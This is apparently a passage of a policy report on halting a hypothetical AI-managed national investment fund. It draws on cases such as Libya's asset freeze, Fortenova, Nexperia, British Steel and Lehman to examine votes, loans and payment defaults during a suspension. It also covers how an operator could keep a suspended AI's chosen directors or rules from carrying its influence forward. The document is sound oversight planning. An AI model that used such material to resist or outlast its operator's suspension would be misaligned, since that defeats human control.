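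The fund has made some progress in 2026 by preparing consolidated accounts to international standards, which the Council had requested for years (Pablo, *Institutional modernisation and strengthening asset protection*, 2026). In June the UN was about to appoint a firm to audit the banks that hold the frozen money (Africa Intelligence, *UN appoints audit firm to review frozen Libyan funds*, 2026). A political agreement now aims for elections within 24 months (EconoTimes, *Security Council Renews Libya Mission for 12 Months, U.K. Says*, 2026). None of these steps will automatically release the money, because the Council has not decided which steps would be enough. A planned halt could avoid this problem by setting restart rules from the beginning.

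### How far the case applies to an owner of domestic companies

The Libyan fund is mainly a foreign investor. According to the Libyan Investment Authority, the fund's financial portfolio in 2024 was 57.5% term deposits, 23.5% shares and 19% investment funds. The share portfolio that the UN experts examined was worth $9 billion across 96 companies, an average of about $94 million each. A large listed company can manage without a passive shareholder of that size, and a borrower can usually replace a maturing bond by selling a new one to someone else. The Libyan case therefore provides little evidence about what happens to companies when a majority owner can no longer vote or lend.

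The fifteen-year freeze is a better guide to the 200 billion that the hypothetical fund holds abroad. A freeze on those assets could last for years without causing an emergency, though the cost would grow if nobody could reinvest the income.

The example fund's domestic work is more like that of Libya's central bank and oil company, which the Council had to release from the freeze within nine months. The collapse of Qadhafi's government made that release politically possible, but the need to pay salaries came first. The first emergency payment took more than five months to agree. If the example fund were halted for five months, it would miss 18.75 billion in payments to citizens.

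Its cash would also pile up much faster than Libya's did. If the fund could collect money but not lend, invest or distribute it, companies would repay all 150 billion of its loans within a year and pay it 45 billion in dividends. It would then hold 195 billion in idle cash, nearly a fifth of the country's annual output, and the companies would have had to borrow the 150 billion elsewhere.

Much of this harm comes from freezing the assets instead of suspending the manager. The Libyan order stopped Qadhafi's officials, but it also bound their successors. An operator who distrusts an AI manager could suspend the AI's access and let someone else renew the loans and make the payments.

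## Who controls the companies when the main owner cannot vote?

An operator who suspends the AI manager must also decide what happens to its votes. If nobody casts them, a company's directors usually stay in office for a while, but control can later pass to a much smaller shareholder. The Libyan fund's stakes were too small to test this. Better evidence comes from the Croatian food group Fortenova and the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, whose largest owners lost their votes. Nobody voted in the owner's place at Fortenova, while a court appointed someone to do so at Nexperia.

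### What shareholders decide

Shareholders elect a company's directors but do not run it from day to day. The directors appoint the chief executive and approve budgets and borrowing, but mergers and changes to the charter, the company's basic rules, also need a shareholder vote. The details differ between countries, so this section uses the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated.

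A shareholders' meeting needs a quorum, the minimum share of votes that must be present for it to decide anything. In Delaware this is a majority of the voting shares unless the company sets another level, which must be at least one third. If an owner with 60% of those shares stays away, at most 40% can be present, so under the majority rule the meeting cannot elect anybody.

The company still has a board, because Delaware directors serve until shareholders elect their successors, unless they resign or lose office earlier. Missing an annual meeting does not invalidate what the company does, so the directors can keep paying staff, signing contracts and borrowing money.

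This protection is temporary. Any shareholder or director can ask a Delaware court to order an annual meeting once it is 30 days overdue or, if the company had set no date, 13 months after the last one. At a meeting ordered by the court, the shares represented count as a quorum, however few, and the candidates with the most votes normally win, so a small group of shareholders could replace the whole board.

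Mergers and most charter changes are harder to pass because they generally need a majority of all voting shares, including those not voted. The other shareholders hold only 40%, so they cannot approve either for as long as the main owner does not vote. The owner's absence protects the board for only about a year.

### How few shares are enough for control

Suppose an owner holds a fraction f of the shares and does not vote. The other shareholders hold 1 − f. If there is a quorum and they all vote, anyone with more than half of their shares wins a simple majority vote. The share of the whole company needed for control is therefore just over:

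(1 − f) / 2

If the owner who cannot vote holds 1.5% of a company, the average stake of Norway's oil fund, a majority requires just over 49.25% of all shares, hardly different from the usual 50%. If that owner holds 60%, a majority requires just over 20%, or just over 10% if only half of the other shares vote.

If the example fund owns 60% of a company worth 5 billion and does not vote, an investor with slightly more than 1 billion of its shares could choose the board. If only half of the remaining shares are voted, slightly more than 500 million would be enough.

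However, the investor would have to wait for a meeting. In Delaware, only the board and people authorised by the company's rules can call a special meeting. A halt of one month might change few boards, unless it fell in the season when most companies hold their annual meetings. A halt of more than a year would leave nearly all of them open to change.

### Fortenova: the second-largest holder takes control

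Fortenova has more than 47,000 employees and annual revenue of more than €5 billion. A Dutch foundation held the shares of Fortenova's parent company and issued depositary receipts, certificates that gave investors the dividends and votes from those shares. SBK Art, a company then owned by the Russian state bank Sberbank, had 41.82% of the receipts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/24* (2026). An investor called Open Pass had 27.52%, and another Russian bank, VTB, had 7.27%.

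After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze Sberbank's assets. The foundation called a meeting for 18 August and refused to let SBK Art in, which left the meeting without a quorum. A second meeting on 30 August also lacked a quorum.

The failures helped the foundation. Its rules normally required Sberbank's participation in important decisions, but they allowed a change without Sberbank if two meetings in a row failed to reach the necessary majority, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie. A court ruled on 6 September that SBK Art could vote, and the foundation cancelled the third meeting. An appeal court reversed that ruling in December, and the third meeting took place on 12 January 2023.

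Excluding SBK Art left 58.18% of the receipts, of which Open Pass had 47%. CMS's *SBK Art's request to initiate inquiry proceedings at Fortenova denied* (2023) confirms that VTB could not vote either. That left 50.91%, of which Open Pass had 54%, enough to win any simple majority vote even if every other eligible holder opposed it.

Most of the other holders who voted in January opposed Open Pass. The proposals passed with 78% of the vote, but CMS reported that only 30% would have been in favour without Open Pass's votes. If x is Open Pass's share of the votes cast, then x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.78, which makes x about 69%. This is higher than its 54% share of the eligible receipts because only about half of the other eligible receipts were voted.

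The meeting reappointed five directors for six years, including Pavao Vujnovac, the owner of Open Pass. It also let the Croatian company's board approve acquisitions and sales of up to €500 million in 2023, according to N1's *Fortenova Group Assembly adopts several decisions*. *Main Fortenova equityholder takes action in Netherlands court* (2023) gives the previous limit as €30–50 million. TA Advisory issued that press release for Saif Alketbi, a Dubai businessman who had bought SBK Art from Sberbank in October 2022. The EU suspected that Sberbank still controlled SBK Art and sanctioned it in December 2022. Alketbi denied that Sberbank still controlled it and called the January proposals a "corporate power-grab".

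Fortenova had urgent reasons to act. It needed to refinance its debt, no auditor would sign its accounts, and the software company SAP was considering ending its services, all because of the Russian banks' supposed influence. The Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies, had doubts about how much power Open Pass was gaining and accepted that the changes were permanent while the sanctions were temporary. It still refused to order an inquiry, because even the appearance of Russian influence could have threatened Fortenova's survival.

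In December 2023, 97% of the holders who could vote approved selling the whole business to a new Dutch company for up to €660 million. The sanctioned holders could not take part in the new company. Their money was to go into a special account that they could use once sanctions allowed, Just Drinks reported.

Fortenova's chief executive said the payment preserved the value of their investment. *Corporate governance and sanctions* (2026), from Brick Court Chambers, where SBK Art's barrister practises, calls the price too low and says a £500 million fraud claim is continuing in the Dutch courts. SBK Art's share of €660 million, in proportion to the receipts it held, would have been about €276 million. Alketbi's side says he opened negotiations for the same stake with an offer of €400 million. Neither figure establishes what the stake was worth, but SBK Art, the largest holder, had no vote on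 the price.

### Why a freeze stops all voting

The first Amsterdam court had let SBK Art vote because the proposals concerned how Fortenova made decisions. Advocatie reports that the judge saw no way to earn money from such a vote. SBK Art later argued that courts should assess each use of its votes separately. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this on 12 March 2026, ruling that a freeze "absolutely and unconditionally" prevents the holder from attending a meeting or voting.

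The court reasoned that the receipts are funds and that voting is a way of using them. Shareholders' decisions affect how a company works and so, at least indirectly, what the receipts are worth. Allowing the votes would also weaken the freeze. According to Akin Gump's *Court of Justice Delivers Landmark Rulings on Freezing of Voting Rights* (2026), earlier EU opinions had reached the same result by treating the vote as an economic resource separate from the share, whereas the court treated it as part of the share.

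Austria's Supreme Court soon applied the ruling to a company that had excluded a shareholder controlled by a sanctioned Russian from its June 2022 annual meeting. The shareholder could not vote even on harmless items, but it kept the right to challenge the meeting's decisions in court, according to *Frozen Shares, Frozen Votes* (2026) by the Austrian law firm KNOETZL. That right gives an owner who cannot vote some protection against the shareholders who still can.

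A shareholder that cannot vote can also lose other rights. The construction group STRABAG has barred its shareholder Rasperia from every general meeting since the war began. It has also frozen Rasperia's dividends, removed its delegate from the supervisory board and reduced its stake to below 25%, according to STRABAG's *CJEU ruling*.

According to Akin Gump, the Court of Justice held in another judgment on the same day that authorities must presume that a sanctioned person with 50% of a company also controls the company's money. The example fund's 60% stake is above this level, unlike SBK Art's 41.82%. A freeze of this kind on the fund could therefore block the bank accounts of every company it owns until each one proved that the fund did not control it.

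### Nexperia: an administrator casts the votes

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers need for headlights, airbags and brakes. Wingtech, a Chinese company, owns it through a subsidiary called Yuching Holding. In autumn 2025 a Dutch minister and a Dutch court intervened in different ways.

The minister of economic affairs used an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to prevent a shortage of chips. For a year, the minister's order would require Nexperia to get the government's permission before moving parts of the business, dismissing executives or making certain other decisions, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The order did not take away Wingtech's votes. The minister suspended it in November 2025.

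The case began when Nexperia itself complained about its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. On 7 October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote on the board. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an independent administrator. Yuching still owns the shares but can no longer vote them. The court left it one share so that it could attend meetings and receive information, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

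The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the two measures as "completely separate", and the court later said that the minister's order played no role in its decision. The administrator kept the votes when the minister suspended the order, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*.

Carmakers soon had to look for other sources of chips, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). China had banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products on 4 October, three days before the court acted, so the transfer of votes did not start the shortage. China later relaxed the ban.

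But the company then split in two. About 70% of its shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia (2026) accuses its managers in China of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misusing company seals, the stamps that Chinese firms use to sign documents. Nexperia is a party to the dispute, and Wingtech blames the court's measures. The court found that the split had severely disrupted production. The administrator had nearly all the votes in the Dutch parent company but could not use them to make managers in Dongguan obey.

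On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement and kept its measures in place until it decides otherwise. It cited strategy changes made without internal consultation and a conflict of interest that the company had not handled carefully, according to Just Auto (2026).

By September 2026 the Dongguan plant was working again, but the legal dispute had grown. Wingtech sued in China in May for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

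On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for a long-term solution. It also ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them or face fines of up to €300 million. The officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or trying to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest. It plans to appeal.

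The temporary measure has lasted thirteen months, and the officials are now considering who should own the company. Anyone who appoints an administrator for the example fund should decide at the start whether the administrator may sell shares and when the appointment ends.

The fund would have one advantage over Nexperia because the AI only manages the fund's shares for somebody else. Transferring the votes to an administrator would take nothing from the owner, whereas Wingtech is fighting to recover its own property. The administrator might still meet resistance from directors and executives the AI had chosen.

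### Four ways to handle the votes

The fund's owner can decide in advance what happens to its votes during a halt:

- **Abstention:** nobody casts them.
- **An administrator:** an independent person decides how to cast them.
- **Standing instructions:** an official casts them according to rules that the owner wrote before the halt.
- **Proportional voting:** an official divides them in the same proportions as the votes of the other shareholders.

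None of these covers shares that the fund has lent out, because the borrower normally gets the votes.

Proportional voting sounds neutral, but it leaves power with the same people as abstention does. Suppose the other shareholders cast Y votes for a proposal and N against, as percentages of all shares, and the fund has F percent. The fund adds F × Y/(Y + N) votes in favour and F × N/(Y + N) against. The totals are:

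- For: Y × (1 + F/(Y + N))
- Against: N × (1 + F/(Y + N))

Both sides grow by the same factor, so the side that was ahead stays ahead. What changes is the number of votes present.

The table applies the four defaults to a proposed merger at one of the example fund's companies, under Delaware's standard rules. Shareholders with 30% of the company's shares attend the meeting. Those with 18% of the shares favour the merger, and those with 12% oppose it. The meeting is valid only if more than 50% of the shares are present, and the merger passes only if more than 50% of all shares are voted for it. The standing instructions are to oppose all mergers.

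| Default | Shares present | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 30% | 18% | 12% | No quorum |
| Administrator | 90% | 18% or 78% | 72% or 12% | The administrator decides |
| Standing instructions | 90% | 18% | 72% | Merger fails |
| Proportional voting | 90% | 54% | 36% | Merger passes |

Here proportional voting triples the weight of every other shareholder's vote. This doesn't change the outcome of an ordinary proposal with a quorum, since 54 to 36 is the same ratio as 18 to 12. But it allows shareholders with 18% to approve a merger that they could not have passed if the fund had abstained. At Fortenova, proportional voting would have solved the quorum problem in August 2022, but it would still have given Open Pass its 78% in January.

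Abstention is tolerable for a few weeks if no important meeting is due. Over a longer period, it exposes boards to takeover and prevents companies from approving mergers or charter changes they may need.

Standing instructions let the fund keep voting its 60% stake without giving anybody new power. They could require votes for the current directors and against mergers, large share issues and charter changes, so that no smaller shareholder could take control. But the same rules would keep a dishonest director in office, or stop a failing company from issuing the shares it needed to survive. The owner should write the instructions without relying on the AI, or the AI would continue to influence the companies after its suspension.

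An administrator can deal with such cases but would have a majority in every company in the country. The objection to the Sanders bill, that one body could coordinate competing companies, would also apply. The owner could reduce this risk by appointing several administrators and giving competing companies to different ones.

The best default for the example fund is probably standing instructions combined with a limited power for administrators to depart from them. The instructions would settle routine votes and protect the current boards, while administrators could step in, for example, to remove a dishonest director or rescue a company. Proportional voting is useful mainly where a meeting needs a quorum and the other shareholders are numerous enough that none of them can dominate it.

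## What happens to companies when their owner stops financing them?

A company whose main owner cannot vote still has directors who can run it. If the owner also stops financing the company, they may run out of money for wages, sometimes within days. How soon this happens depends on the way the owner's money reaches the company.

### Six ways an owner finances a company

The simplest way for an owner to finance a company is to leave profits in it. If the company earns 10 million and pays 5 million in dividends, it has 5 million left to spend on equipment or keep in reserve. The owner can also buy new shares, which gives the company money it never has to repay, or lend it money, which it must repay on an agreed date.

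A credit line is a promise to lend up to a set limit whenever the company asks. Companies often use one to pay staff while they wait for customers to pay them. A guarantee is the owner's promise to a bank to repay the company's debt if the company cannot.

In some groups of companies, the bank moves each company's balance into one central account every evening, so that companies with spare cash cover those that are short. Whoever controls that account can stop a profitable company from paying its staff.

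| Form of finance | What happens if the owner stops | When wages are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cash account | The company cannot withdraw money, including its own | Next payday |
| Credit line | The company cannot borrow while it waits for customers to pay | Next payday, or within weeks |
| Loan | The company must repay it in full at maturity | When the next loan matures |
| Guarantee | Banks may refuse to renew their own loans | When the next bank loan matures |
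| New shares | The company cannot raise capital from its main owner | Soon if it is losing money, otherwise much later |
| Retained profits | Nothing at first, because the company already has the money | Not directly |

A maturing loan can threaten wages even if the company borrowed the money for something else. Suppose a company receives 30 million a month from its customers and spends 29 million, including 10 million on wages. It has 20 million in the bank and owes its owner 36 million, which it borrowed three years ago to buy a machine. If the loan matures at the end of the month, the company will have 21 million and be 15 million short.

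Normally the owner would renew the loan when it came due, and no money would change hands. If a halt prevents this, a company that makes a profit every month can fail. The suspended manager cannot agree to delay the repayment, and if the company misses it in order to pay its staff, its other lenders often gain the right to demand their money too.

### The weekend of Silicon Valley Bank's failure

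Losing access to a bank account has the same immediate effect on a company as losing access to a shared cash account. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had many technology startups as customers, on Friday 10 March 2023. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and thousands of startups scrambled to make payroll, as Confino (2023) reported.

Fortune (2023) described a firm with 40 employees that expected the insured money to run out quickly and was considering unpaid leave. Connecticut Public's *Silicon Valley Bank failure could wipe out 'a whole generation of startups'* (2023) described another that had just paid its staff and had until 20 March to find the money for the next payroll. Miller, Roof and Anand (2023) heard of startups that were considering layoffs because it is illegal to keep employees without paying them. Another startup had to postpone layoffs because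 it could no longer afford severance pay.

On the Sunday, regulators promised to protect all deposits. A startup called Co:Create had accounts at several banks, so it had already moved its payroll and supplier payments to another one on the Friday. Switching banks works only if the other banks are open and willing to deal with the company.

### East Germany in July 1990

Most East German companies had no such alternative in the summer of 1990. *Die Treuhandanstalt 1990-1994* (Böick, 2015) reports that the Treuhandanstalt owned more than 8,000 industrial firms with over four million workers. IAB-Forum puts the number at about 8,500 firms. The agency had about 100 employees that spring, or one for every 80 firms.

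On 1 July East Germany adopted the West German currency, the D-Mark. Firms had to pay one D-Mark for every East German mark of wages, but they received only one D-Mark for every two marks they held in cash. They also lost customers, because buyers in Eastern Europe could not afford prices in D-Marks and East Germans preferred Western goods.

According to the record of East Germany's parliament, the Volkskammer (1990), the economics minister said in June that the firms would need loans from commercial banks, and that the banks would want a guarantee only the Treuhandanstalt could give. West German banks hesitated to lend because they could not tell which firms would survive. So even a firm that borrowed from a bank depended on its owner, the Treuhandanstalt, to guarantee the loan.

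In July the firms requested more than DM 20 billion in credit, according to Böick. Mattfeldt, in *Die gesamtwirtschaftliche Liquiditätsklemme der DDR-Wirtschaft*, gives the total as DM 23.5 billion, from 7,500 of the 8,000 firms. This was more than the East German economy produced in a month, about DM 20 billion by his estimate. The firms received about DM 10 billion, 43% of what they had asked for. They spent nearly DM 8 billion of it on wages, a little under DM 2,000 per worker.

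That left about 2 billion for suppliers. Mattfeldt adds that firms were allowed to use at most 41% of the credit to pay one another, though by his figures they stayed below that limit. A firm whose customers did not pay could not pay its own suppliers, and people began to call East Germany "the land of unpaid bills". Firms short of money cancelled orders, including those for parts they needed to keep working.

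The Treuhandanstalt was also breaking up large industrial groups, which increased the need for cash. One glass manufacturer with 12 plants became 18 separate companies. Deliveries between the plants had been entries in the group's books, but now the companies had to pay each other for them.

In August the West German finance ministry and the Treuhandanstalt set up a committee of about 100 auditors and consultants to judge whether each firm could survive. From the autumn, firms had to submit business plans, which the committee graded on a scale from immediate sale to closure. The Treuhandanstalt usually followed the committee's advice. On 2 October the agency announced that it would close Pentacon, a camera maker with more than 5,600 workers, because Pentacon could not sell its cameras for what they cost to make.

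These judgements took months, but the firms had to pay wages in July. An owner in this position has to finance sound and hopeless firms alike at first, and tell them apart later.

Mattfeldt, who worked in the East German economics ministry at the time, blames the crisis mainly on a shortage of money, which he thinks cost jobs even in firms that could have survived. Some officials in the ministry tried to get another DM 30 billion for the economy, but the West German side refused because it feared inflation. But production in July was 35% lower than in June, according to a speaker in the Volkskammer, so many firms were also short of customers. More credit would have let these firms pay their workers for longer without helping them sell more.

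The case is therefore weak evidence of how many firms fail purely for lack of credit, though it better shows how quickly nearly all the companies in a country can come to need the same owner.

### British Steel in 2025 and 2026

A company can also stop operating because its owner no longer pays for materials. The Chinese group Jingye bought British Steel in 2020. British Steel has the UK's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire, and supplies 80% of the steel used by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks.

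A blast furnace burns coke, a fuel made from coal, to turn iron ore into molten iron. Workers have to add ore and coke and drain the iron day and night. A car factory can wait for the next delivery if it runs out of parts, but if a blast furnace runs out of materials, it cools and the iron inside can set solid. Restarting it is then costly and complicated, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026).

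Jingye said in March 2025 that British Steel was losing £700,000 a day. On 24 March the government offered £500 million towards replacing the blast furnaces with electric ones, which melt scrap metal and can run without coke. Jingye thought the offer was too low and its conditions too demanding. It began consulting staff on a proposal to close the furnaces as early as June.

The furnaces might not have lasted that long. On 31 March the UK's business department learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. It offered to buy the materials itself, but the two sides did not agree.

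Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act lets a minister give a steel company instructions in order to keep it operating. Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and to the company's accounts, and British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. On 25 April it had only one day's supply of iron ore pellets above the minimum level. Stocks then recovered, and both furnaces kept running.

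The government had no time to work out whether this was worth the money. On 28 March its officials had advised that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe". They lacked the information for the usual assessment, so the minister had to formally order them to go ahead.

By 31 January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, of which £359 million went to British Steel for materials, wages, energy and other costs. This funding averaged about £1.2 million a day, well above the loss Jingye had reported, though the two figures are not directly comparable because rebuilding stocks uses cash without counting as a loss. Legally the money is a loan, but the National Audit Office sees no clear prospect that the company can repay it.

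Jingye owned all the shares throughout this period. The government nationalised the company in July 2026 (ABC News, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026), and Jingye is reportedly seeking compensation (Eastern Eye, *Why the UK nationalised British Steel and what it means*). In September British Steel was still costing taxpayers £1.3 million a day, and the government had no credible plan to make it financially sustainable, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026).

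The rescue may cost more than closure would have cost the local economy. A government unit estimated in January 2025 that closure could destroy up to 10,000 jobs and reduce local output by up to £802 million over five years. At the rate of spending up to January 2026, the cost of the rescue could pass £1.5 billion in 2028. However, the closure estimate leaves out effects elsewhere in the country, such as those on the railways.

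Refusing money can be expensive too. In 2019 British Steel's previous owner asked the government for another £30 million and did not get it. The company became insolvent, and payments to the official who took charge of it came to £604 million.

### The monthly gap in the example fund

If a halt stops the example fund's lending, companies have to find 12.5 billion a month to repay loans that the AI would have renewed. That is 37.5% of the national payroll of about 33 billion a month. It also happens to equal the companies' total monthly earnings.

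Companies as a group could therefore repay the loans out of their earnings, assuming they receive those earnings as cash. But they would have to stop reinvesting and stop all dividends, including the 3.75 billion a month that the fund passes on to citizens. If they kept paying dividends, they would have 6.25 billion a month of retained profits to repay the loans. The other 6.25 billion would have to come from reserves, new borrowing or cuts, and wages are the largest cost most companies could cut.

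The gap could be much worse for individual companies. Suppose every company has one loan from the fund, and a twelfth of them must repay each month. The companies whose loans mature in the first month owe 12.5 billion, but together they earn only about 1 billion that month. They are short by about 11.5 billion, roughly four times their monthly wage bill of 2.8 billion. The other eleven-twelfths have nothing to repay yet, so a one-month halt would put some companies in serious danger and leave most almost unaffected.

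After three months, the frozen fund would hold 37.5 billion of repayments, more than a month's wages for the whole country. If it keeps this money in ordinary banks, the banks may be able to lend some of it to the companies that need it. If it has to move the money to the central bank, ordinary banks lose those deposits and have less to lend. Something similar happened in East Germany, where workers spent much of their pay on Western goods and the money ended up in West German firms' accounts.

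The example fund's companies would have more time than the East German ones did. East German companies' credit requests in July 1990 came to almost 120% of a month's national output, whereas the example companies would miss 12.5 billion in loans each month, only 15% of their country's monthly output. The missed loans would take nearly eight months to reach the same proportion. The example companies also still have customers and make profits. They would be worse off in one respect, though, because the Treuhandanstalt could approve at least some of the credit, while no company would get any if a total stop left nobody in charge of the fund's lending.

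### Which companies could borrow elsewhere

A large exporter with steady profits, property to pledge and accounts at several banks could probably replace its loan within weeks, perhaps from a foreign bank. A small firm that has only ever borrowed from the fund would take longer, because a new lender would have to examine its accounts from the beginning. A company that is losing money might find nobody willing to lend to it, and in British Steel's case only the government was willing.

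In an ordinary economy, a company that loses one lender can usually ask others, most of which have money to lend. If the example fund were halted, thousands of companies would ask the same few lenders at once. Suppose the other lenders together have 300 billion in loans to companies. They would have to increase that total by half over a year to replace the fund's 150 billion.

Banks would also need more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers do not repay. If they needed 10 of capital for every 100 they lend, another 150 billion of loans would require 15 billion of capital. Banks can raise this by selling new shares, but the fund also owns 60% of every bank and would normally buy 9 billion worth of the new shares to keep its stake. During the halt it could not buy any, so the other shareholders would have to buy all 15 billion worth or the banks would have to lend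 less.

A bank may also lend cheaply to a company the fund owns because it expects the fund to rescue the company if it gets into trouble. Once the fund is frozen, the bank has to judge whether the company can repay without that help, at a time when its customers and suppliers may be in difficulty too. Even a company with no debt could run short of cash if its customers stopped paying their bills, as many East German firms did.

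Because ownership is concentrated, the example fund's borrowers would lose several alternatives at once, unlike the companies in which Libya's fund invested. The halt would also affect the borrowers' banks, their customers and the guarantees behind their other loans.

### Wages are at risk first, investment later

A company that needs cash can often keep paying wages for a while by postponing investment, such as the purchase of new machines. A halt may therefore reduce national investment well before it causes widespread layoffs, and most people would not notice the effects of the lost investment for years.

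The example fund's companies retain 75 billion in profits a year, equal to 7.5% of GDP. Suppose the halt lasts a year and other lenders replace 100 billion of the 150 billion in maturing loans. If the companies repay the remaining 50 billion from retained profits, they have only 25 billion left to invest, a cut of two-thirds. If the halt lasts only a month and other lenders again replace two-thirds of the maturing loans, the cut is about 4 billion, and companies could probably make up most of it later.

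Investment can also fall short while wages continue. Jingye said in 2020 that it would invest £1.2 billion in British Steel. It paid for some new facilities, but its talks with the government about electric furnaces went on for more than two years without a result. The workers kept their jobs during that time, but the shortage of raw materials then put those jobs at risk within weeks.

The government's intervention dealt with the urgent problem first. By January 2026 British Steel had spent only about £1 million of the government's money on investment, and the business department was avoiding projects that might not fit a long-term plan. The company had missed its production target almost every week since April 2025, partly because its equipment was old and earlier maintenance spending had been too low.

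In East Germany, buyers supplied much of the money for investment. In August 1990, four West German companies agreed to take over the electricity supply and promised to invest more than DM 30 billion. The example fund could not bring in buyers like these while its trading authority was suspended. Its companies could keep their existing factories running for months if somebody renewed their loans, but projects that needed new capital from the fund would have to wait.

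## Which payments fall due during a total stop, and how soon?

Some of the fund's own payments fall due before any company in its portfolio misses a payroll. If a total stop leaves nobody able to make them, banks could begin ending the fund's contracts on the third day, even though its assets are worth far more than its debts.

### What the fund owes

When an investor buys shares, the money and shares change hands at settlement, shortly after the trade. US trades have settled in one business day since May 2024, according to Euroclear's *T+1 in the UK*. Most trades in the UK and the EU still take two days, but both plan to move to one on 11 October 2027, according to the British government's *Mandating T+1 settlement in the UK* (2025). If the fund buys shares in London on a Monday and its operator halts the AI that evening, the payment is still due on Wednesday. Cancelling the fund's open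 orders does not cancel this payment, because the trade has already happened.

The fund may also face margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral (assets that secure a debt) after a position loses value. When a currency contract moves 2 billion in a bank's favour, the bank stands to lose that sum if the fund fails, so it asks for the money, often within a day. Margin on currency contracts is partly negotiable. According to the law firm White & Case, the US margin rules do not apply to currency forwards, the kind of contract in the example fund's hedge. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, also excludes sovereign entities from the financial customers its margin rule covers. A state fund might therefore persuade its banks to do without daily margin, though they would probably charge for the extra risk.

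Many investors also borrow for very short periods through repurchase agreements, or repos. The borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, perhaps the next day, at a slightly higher price. To keep the money, the borrower must find a willing lender each time an agreement ends. The example fund has no such loans.

A fund that lends out shares usually takes collateral from the borrower, often in cash, and has to give it back when the borrower returns the shares. Suppose the example fund lends 5 billion of its foreign shares against 5.1 billion in cash. It keeps 1.1 billion in the bank and buys short-term bonds with the rest. If borrowers return two-fifths of the shares, the fund owes them 2.04 billion and has to sell 0.94 billion of bonds to pay. During a total stop nobody could sell the bonds or send the cash. The new British settlement rule exempts share lending and repos, so the date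 for returning the cash depends on the contract.

### From a missed payment to a default

Banks and large investors usually sign one master contract that governs all their private derivatives trades with each other, including currency hedges. The standard version is the *2002 Master Agreement* from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

If the fund misses a payment under this contract, the bank can send it a notice. If the fund still hasn't paid by the end of the next business day, it is in default. The previous version, from 1992, allowed three business days, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2003). Margin usually comes under a separate collateral agreement, which may set its own grace period.

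Once the fund is in default, the bank can end every trade under the contract on the day its notice takes effect. The bank calculates the cost of replacing the trades, adds whatever the fund has failed to pay, and subtracts anything the bank owes the fund. If replacing a currency contract would cost the bank 310 million and nothing else is outstanding, the fund owes 310 million as soon as the bank gives notice of the amount. If the currency contract had moved in the fund's favour, the bank would have to pay the fund. The bank may also hold back its own payments while the default continues.

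A default in one kind of business can trigger a default in another. If the fund fails to return cash to a bank that borrowed its shares, and the bank ends the loan as a result, that can count as a default under the fund's master contract with the same bank. The two sides can also agree to treat unpaid debts to other lenders as a default. Or they can leave such clauses out, as Royal Bank of Canada and the British company PMF 2026-1 did in a contract signed in June 2026.

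ISDA excuses some missed payments. If a new law makes a payment illegal, the payment is deferred for up to three business days, and the delay is not a default. If an act of state or another event beyond the fund's control prevents the payment, the deferral can last up to eight business days. Afterwards, either side may end the affected trades. There is no waiting period for margin that is actually due, so the bank can end those trades immediately.

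A UN asset freeze like Libya's would probably qualify for this relief, because it makes payment unlawful. A stop by the fund's own operator probably would not, because the relief for illegality excludes a party's own actions, and the relief for acts of state requires an event beyond that party's control. A halt ordered by the government is harder to classify. A fund that is legally separate from the state could argue that the order was outside its control, but its banks might reply that the government and the fund are effectively the same party.

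Two other clauses could put the fund in default even if its operator had planned for every payment. A party defaults if it becomes subject to the appointment of an administrator, trustee, "or other similar official" over substantially all its assets. The clause is about bankruptcy, so a court might not apply it to a healthy fund with a replacement manager, but a bank that wanted to end its trades could argue that it applies. A party also defaults if it, or somebody appointed to run it, challenges the validity of its trades. An operator who suspected that the AI had made improper trades would therefore have to be careful about declaring them void.

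### What mass termination did to Lehman Brothers

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, thousands of its trading partners used these termination rights at about the same time. Lehman had derivatives with a nominal value of $35 trillion, about 5% of the world total, according to Fleming and Sarkar in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014). It had made more than 900,000 trades under more than 6,000 contracts. The parent company guaranteed almost all of these trades, so its bankruptcy put them in default before the subsidiaries that had made them went bankrupt.

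By 13 November, 733,000 of the trades had ended. Within five weeks, about 80% of one Lehman subsidiary's trading partners had terminated their contracts. Those who would have owed Lehman money on termination mostly kept their contracts open, but many refused to make the regular payments on the grounds that Lehman was in default.

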